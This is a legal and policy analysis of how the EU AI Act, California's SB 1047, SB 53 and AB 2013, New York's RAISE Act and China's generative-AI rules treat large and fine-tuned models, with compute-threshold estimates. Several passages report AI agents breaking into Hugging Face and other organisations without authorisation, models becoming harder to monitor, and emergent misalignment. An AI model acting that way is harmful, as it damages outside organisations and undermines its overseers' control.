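DeepSeek V4-Pro is the closest case. The Decoder reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and that DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, gives its pre-training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives:

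6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

With 6% more training compute, the model would reach the 10^25 threshold. "More than 32 trillion" tokens could mean 34 trillion, which would be enough, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training also count, so the model is more likely above the threshold than below it. If so, DeepSeek must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 to 55. Otherwise, it can use the open-source exemption and must provide little more than a copyright policy and a training summary.

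Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. If about 65 billion of its parameters are active for each token, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 26 trillion training tokens. Moonshot used about 31 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5, so K3 would be below the threshold only if it was trained on noticeably less data than K2.5. Other recent open-weight models may also be above the threshold, but Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for several of them, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

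The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The average difference was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 of November 2025 and GPT-5.2 of December 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

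A developer in this position might use the lag to contest its classification, since the upper tier is meant for models that match the most advanced ones. The Commission has not said how many months behind a model must be for such a challenge to succeed. If four months were enough, nearly every follower could leave the tier this way, and the safety duties would apply only to the few leading laboratories.

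### What the developers have signed and disclosed

Among the developers of these models, OpenAI and Mistral AI signed the Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is publicly known to have joined since.

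A company that has not signed the Code still has the same legal duties. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model is general-purpose and whether it has systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that acts as representative for model providers, so he has seen the requests from the recipients' side, but he also has a commercial interest in companies appointing representatives.

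Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Moonshot or DeepSeek has done any of this. Neither is publicly known to have notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk or to have appointed a representative in the EU, but providers do not have to announce a notification. The absence of a published safety report is also weak evidence. Under the Code, signatories send their reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

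This secrecy is awkward for companies that build on open models. A firm that plans to fine-tune Kimi K3 would benefit from knowing whether Moonshot has assessed the model's risks, and whether the assessment covered fine-tuning. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. If Kimi K3 were listed, the firm would at least know which tier the original model is in, and therefore which obligations it would have after passing the one-third threshold.

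### Models released before August 2025

The four oldest models in the table are the clearest cases above 10^25 FLOP, but their developers have until 2 August 2027 to meet the safety duties, because Article 111(3) gives a transition period to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. xAI had offered Grok-2 since 2024, although it published the weights only in August 2025, so the earlier date should count. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, so the transition does not cover it, but its compute puts it in the lower tier.

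Of the models in the table, the safety duties therefore now apply to Kimi K3, if the estimate is right, and perhaps to DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The law firm Simmons & Simmons has argued that modified versions of older models should share the transition. Its *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (1 July 2025) considers a modifier who releases a new version after the August 2025 date while the original is still in its transition. The firm said it would be "farcical" if a minor adjustment brought duties when the whole original model had none. It also raised the problem of missing original documentation, as did Endal and colleagues. Many modifiers are small companies, and the burden could delay products. They would also risk private lawsuits from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, while the original developer was protected. The firm therefore asked the Commission to extend the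 transition to every modified version, because a line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary and hard to apply.

The Commission drew such a line less than three weeks later. Under its one-third rule, minor adjustments do not normally make anyone a provider, which removes the most persuasive part of the argument. Very large modifications of older models remain a problem. If a company spends 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on retraining Llama 3.1-405B, 39% of the original compute, and releases the result in December 2026, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, while Meta has until August 2027 to comply for the original.

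On a plain reading of Article 111, the company has to comply at once, because it placed its model on the market after August 2025. The argument about missing documents still has some force here, since the company cannot describe how Meta filtered its data or why it chose a particular design, and Meta does not yet have to help. The argument is much weaker for the safety duties. The company has the finished model and can test it whether or not Meta has documented the original, and if it can pay for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of compute, it can also pay for the tests. The transition is meant to give providers time to bring existing models into line, and this company chose to make a new one when the rules were already known.

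The Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so Meta, as the original developer, could release another fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 in 2026 and plausibly keep the 2027 deadline for it. On the plain reading, an outsider who made the same version with more than a third of the original compute would not get that deadline.

### Whether to raise the threshold

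Legislators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated because it reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. Developers had since passed it so often that it no longer singled out a few exceptional models. Experts and EU governments wanted an update, and Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the rules could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

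Article 51 lets the Commission amend the thresholds without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission had announced no such act by early December 2026, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

The case for a higher threshold rests on the Act's definition of the upper tier, which refers to the most advanced models. Models improve every year, so a fixed threshold eventually covers some that are well behind the most advanced. A small developer then owes the full safety duties, even though larger companies may have released more capable models many months earlier.

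However, developers also learn to get more from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. GPT-4 scored between 122 and 126 on Epoch AI's index, depending on the version. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute. It also scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142 with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold chosen with GPT-4 in mind therefore leaves out an open-weight model that is much more capable than GPT-4.

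The two arguments conflict because they assume different purposes for the safety duties. The first assumes the duties are meant for whichever models are currently the most powerful, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. The second assumes they are meant for any model that could help someone attack a hospital's network, so it matters little whether a better model exists. The Act's definition favours the first view, but the harms it lists, to public health, security and fundamental rights, do not shrink when a competitor releases a stronger model. The second view is stronger for open-weight models, because their release cannot be reversed.

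If the threshold were raised tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain above it among the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. All four of the open-weight models would drop into the lower tier, as would DeepSeek V4-Pro, Cursor's Composer 2.5 (at an estimated 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP) and, very probably, Kimi K3. Their developers would no longer owe the safety duties unless the Commission designated the models individually.

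Modifiers would also have fewer obligations. The company that retrains Llama 3.1-405B in the earlier example would need documentation and a copyright policy but no risk assessment. Modifiers who do not know the compute of an original model with systemic risk use a fallback value of a third of the threshold, which the Commission would presumably raise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The relief would be temporary. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so a new threshold would start the same debate again within a few years. The Commission could instead keep 10^25 and give models that lag behind the frontier fewer safety duties. The Code already moves slightly in this direction by exempting models from outside evaluation if they closely resemble one already assessed.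 Going further would probably require legislation, because Article 55 sets the same duties for the whole tier.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it could be several times the annual revenue of a small follower, although the actual fine must be proportionate.

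*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine. The most drastic measure is removal from the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This would work almost immediately against a closed model, because the provider can switch off access in the EU. The Commission could also order Moonshot to stop distributing Kimi K3's weights in the EU, but companies that had already downloaded them would still have working copies.

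### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler reports that the office called each one a "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests come before any formal investigation. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

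Euractiv interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about the contents. On safety, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal it;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

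On copyright, the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, while *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, gives the same number for requests that mostly concerned safety and copyright. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to explain their safety work. Virkkunen said that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

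The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman said they are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Asian recipients may well include Chinese developers of open-weight models, since these are among the most widely used models from the region, but nobody has confirmed this. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none replied immediately.

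Only OpenAI and Anthropic have since been named. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, says that the AI Office questioned both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions concerned an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic models' unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is the question Andrš raised about the internal-only research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

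In November, the Commission asked the two companies follow-up questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

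By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine, formal investigation or order to withdraw a model under these rules. No public action concerned a downstream modifier, and none concerned a developer because of its open-weight model. Cursor is the most obvious modifier to question, but it is not known whether it was among the unnamed recipients.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission had good reason to start with companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Even so, this record would teach a follower that it should publish its training summary, but very little about the safety work expected of it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission also faces criticism within the EU over the pace and staffing of its enforcement. With limited staff, the Commission is likely to deal with the largest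 laboratories before followers.

The AI Office has set up other ways to find problems. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The channel could help companies that build on an open model and cannot get the developer to share information they are entitled to.

### Checking the declared compute

The threshold works only if developers calculate their compute correctly and report it honestly. In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute and evaluation results.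 They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The complaint is fair. With the permitted 30% margin of error, a developer whose model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could, without lying, estimate 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so whether it crosses the threshold could depend entirely on the estimation method.

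Outsiders cannot easily use a model's performance to correct such an estimate. Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute by applying the method to models whose compute it knew. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believed were below the threshold, though it could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

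The training compute of open-weight models is easier to check than that of closed ones. Anyone can count the parameters and see how many are active for each token, so the main unknown is the amount of training data. The AI Office can also compare two independent calculations of compute, one from the token count and one from the chips and running time. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. Training on that scale leaves cloud invoices, electricity bills and logs that a developer would struggle to falsify consistently. The AI Office would still have to obtain these records, which may be difficult if the data centre is in China.

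The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. If evaluators working inside a company had access to its training records as well as the model, they could check both the declared compute and the safety tests.

Such checks would be least effective for modifiers. A company that believes it is below the one-third threshold declares nothing, and the AI Office's powers to demand documents and model access are directed at providers. A modifier could answer a request by denying that it is a provider, and the Commission would then have to make its own estimates of the modifier's compute and the original developer's. Public lists would not help the Commission find such companies either, because Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions of a large model separately.

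## How California, New York and China treat modified models

California, New York and China also have rules that could apply to a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. California and New York count training compute, as the European Commission does under its one-third rule. But they regulate only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. China sets no compute threshold and regulates whoever offers the service to the public.

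An example shows how much the rules differ. A firm with twenty employees and $5 million in annual revenue downloads a leading open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model with 1% of that compute (5 × 10^23 FLOP), which costs about $700,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier, and offers the result to the public as a chatbot.

### SB 1047 and covered model derivatives

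California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Unlike the laws that followed it, the bill stated explicitly who would be responsible for a fine-tuned model.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. It then had the same duties as a company that trained a covered model from scratch.

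Below that level, the bill called the result a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning. The original developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, describing how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications;
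- take reasonable care to build in safeguards that would prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon;
- withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm.

SB 1047's duties to assess and reduce risk explicitly covered modifications made by other people. The EU's Code of Practice is less clear about ordinary fine-tuning. SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for using the model. A developer of open weights therefore could not have used its licence to make fine-tuners liable for the developer's own breaches.

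The bill made some allowance for open-weight models. Its requirement that developers be able to shut down a model covered only the copies and derivatives they controlled, not downloaded ones. Harm counted as critical harm only if the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the smallest amount of compute that could make an original model covered. The European Commission's threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original model, but SB 1047's did not depend on the original model's compute. For an original trained with 10^27 FLOP, a modifier would have become the developer under SB 1047 after using 3% of the original compute, compared with 33% under the EU rule. California's Government Operations Agency was to update the threshold every year from 2027.

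Read literally, the definition of a derivative excluded cheaper fine-tunes, which was a drafting problem. It included fine-tuned copies that used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. At the assumed prices, $10 million buys about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a version fine-tuned with less compute would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative.

The legislators probably did not intend to exclude the cheapest modifications. The bill counted fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards as post-training modifications, and it required the original developer's protocol to address the risks of all such modifications. The original developer would therefore have had to test for the risks of cheap fine-tuning even if the resulting model did not meet the bill's definition of a derivative.

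In the example, however, SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on anyone. The original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, half the bill's threshold, so the bill would have covered neither that model nor the fine-tuned version.

### SB 53's cumulative count

California enacted a narrower law a year later. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The act has no separate category for derivative models and no threshold for fine-tuning.

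California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the archived copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the count the same way.

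The count is straightforward when one company does all the training. If it uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The count is harder to apply when a second company does the later training, because the law imposes duties only on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

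Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small firm adds 1%, or 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 2.02 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. Whether the firm is a frontier developer depends on whose compute counts:

- If only the firm's own compute counts, it has used a fiftieth of the threshold and has no duties.
- If the firm inherits the original developer's compute, it is a frontier developer, and so is anyone who fine-tunes the same model on a few hundred examples.

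The text gives some support to each reading. The definition of a frontier developer refers to what "the person has used", which would be odd wording if it were meant to include another company's training. But the rule for counting compute refers to modifications of a "preceding foundation model" and does not require the same company to have trained it.

The first reading is more likely. In its findings, the legislature said that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and that smaller companies' models might need further legislation if they became dangerous. It is therefore unlikely to have meant the same law to cover every hobbyist who fine-tuned a large enough model.

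That reading leaves a gap like the one in the EU guidelines. If an original model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is above the 10^26 threshold. Neither company has used that much compute itself, so there may be a frontier model without a frontier developer.

### The revenue test and the duties in SB 53

Most of the law's safety duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the transparency report for developers with less revenue as "less stringent".

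All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules do not require them to test a model for dangers.

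Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Their reports must summarise their risk assessments and the results. However, the law largely lets each developer decide what its framework says, including when a modification to one of its own models is substantial enough to need a new report.

The revenue test includes affiliates, so a small subsidiary of a large company can have the full set of duties. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX and would have to count SpaceX's revenue. But SB 53 does not apply to Cursor's Composer 2.5, because the model's estimated total of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold, even though Cursor very probably has provider duties for it in the EU. A new laboratory could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP and have to provide only the basic report until it had enough revenue.

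Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Even if the original developer's compute counted toward the small firm's total, the state could not fine the firm under this provision for failing to publish a report. But the law lets employees with safety responsibilities sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers.

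By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. It could use the first review to settle whose compute counts.

### Training-data disclosure in California

Another California law, AB 2013 of 2024, has a much wider scope. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, it requires the developer of a generative AI system offered to Californians to post documentation of the system's training data. The requirement also applies to a "substantial modification" of such a system, which the statute defines as a change that materially affects functionality or performance, expressly including the results of retraining or fine-tuning.

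AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold. If the small firm's fine-tuning materially changes how the chatbot performs, the firm must publish a summary of the training data. The law refers to data "used by the developer", so the firm can reasonably limit the summary to its own fine-tuning data. The law does not require the firm to assess or reduce any risk.

xAI challenged the law and asked a federal court to suspend it. The court refused, and in July 2026 California urged the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

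### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has duties under the amended text yet. These dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

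A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version signed in December covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. A distilled model was covered only if its compute cost more than $5 million. At the assumed prices, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the law could have covered a distilled model trained with about a twenty-eighth of the compute normally required.

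The European Commission does not count the teacher model's training, a weakness that the New York rule addressed. The New York rule would still not have covered small companies, because the Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

The amendment removed the distillation rule and the cost test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition of a frontier model comes almost word for word from California's law. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, cumulative compute count and $500 million revenue test. As in California, it is therefore unclear whether the original developer's compute counts toward a modifier's total.

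A distilled model is now covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition counts the original training run of a "preceding foundation model" and the modifications applied to it. A teacher model that only supplies training examples does not fit that description, so its training compute is not counted.

The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's law in several other ways:

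- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, not 15 days.
- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its costs.
- Penalties, again only for large frontier developers, go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

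The Act does not give injured people a right to sue for violations. It also lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, and a modifier would be an obvious candidate. SB 1047 would have made it harder for the original developer to shift responsibility like this.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The treatment of modified models fits this pattern, since neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains SB 1047's explicit duty to prevent harm from derivatives or the original RAISE Act's rule on distillation.

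### Federal proposals to override the state laws

Federal law has not displaced either state's law, although two proposals in Congress could. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would set federal transparency and incident-reporting rules for frontier models and restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the Act could override three state laws on frontier developers.

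Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so either proposal could end some or all of its requirements. Preemption would change little for the small firm, because the two frontier laws give it no duties that a state can enforce with fines.

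### Filing and registration in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. A company is responsible for the service it offers, regardless of who trained the model or how much compute the training took. The measures contain no exemption for open-source models, but they do not cover companies that use a model only internally.

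In China, a provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly, so a general chatbot for the public will probably be covered. The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The application includes a security assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Although the process is called filing, in practice the provider needs approval before launch.

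Applications that directly call an already filed model can use a lighter procedure, registration with the local office. In January 2025, the Cyberspace Administration announced that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, and that 105 applications had registered during that year. Applications must show users which filed model they use and its filing number.

The distinction determines how much work a downstream company has to do. A travel company that connects its app to a filed model through an API and writes instructions for it has not changed the model, so it can register. If the company fine-tunes the model on its own data, it no longer directly calls the version the authorities reviewed, and the safer reading is that it needs its own filing. The distinction comes from the regulator's description of the two procedures. The Interim Measures do not state it or set a minimum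 size for fine-tuning.

The measures also require providers to use lawfully sourced data and foundation models for all training, including later optimisation. In 2024, the technical document TC260-003 added that a company building on another developer's foundation model had to use a filed one. This favoured Chinese models over foreign open-weight ones, whose developers had usually not filed them. Providers are responsible for generated content as its producers, and when they find illegal content, they must stop it and correct the model.

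### The tests in China's national standard

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to assess a generative AI service. It is formally only recommended, but a company that wants to complete its filing has good reason to follow it. It developed out of TC260-003 and lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of others' rights.

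The provider first checks the training data. Its reviewers inspect at least 4,000 randomly selected items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. At a minute per item, one person could do this in under two working weeks. The provider also runs keyword filters and classifiers on at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

The provider then tests the model's answers:

| Test | Size of the question bank | Questions sampled | Result required |
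|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

All the numbers of questions are minimums. The last test discourages providers from passing the second by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

A fine-tuner that follows the Chinese standard has to test its finished model, while a company below the EU's one-third threshold does not have to. But many of the tests enforce political censorship, and a good result would not show that a model is safe from the risks covered by the AI Act's upper tier. TC260-003 advised providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for them.

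The 90% threshold is also too lenient to reliably detect emergent misalignment. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 6% of the questions they had chosen in advance. If it failed the Chinese test at the same rate, it would score 94% and pass.

### One fine-tuned model under each set of rules

In the EU, the firm that fine-tunes with 1% of the original compute would normally have no duties as a model provider, because it is well below the one-third threshold. The same would be true if it could not estimate the original compute, because its 5 × 10^23 FLOP is also below the fallback value of 3.3 × 10^24 for models with systemic risk. It would still be the provider of the chatbot as an AI system and would have to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

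The table shows the firm's duties for this model and for a larger original trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows the duties of the larger model's developer. The assumptions are that this developer's models are available in each market, that the fine-tuning materially changes performance, and that the Chinese regulator requires a filing.

| Rules | Firm, original of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Firm, original of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Developer of the larger original |
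|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | None | None | Documentation; assess and reduce systemic risk |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | None | Assess and reduce risk, including from later modifications |
| California, SB 53 | None | Probably none; at most a basic report and incident reports | Basic report and incident reports; risk framework and assessments if revenue exceeds $500 million |
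| California, AB 2013 | Training-data summary | Training-data summary | Training-data summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Probably none; at most a basic report and incident reports | As under SB 53, with a disclosure statement if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| China, as of late 2025 | Filing; check data and test answers | Filing; check data and test answers | Filing and the same tests if it offers a public service |

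The differences would matter most if the firm deliberately trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This would not normally change its duties as a model provider in the EU, because the amount of compute would be the same, or its position under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have required the developer of the larger original model to prepare for such a change before releasing the weights. In China, the firm would probably fail the refusal test and could not properly complete its filing, although someone who published the modified weights without offering a service might avoid the procedure.
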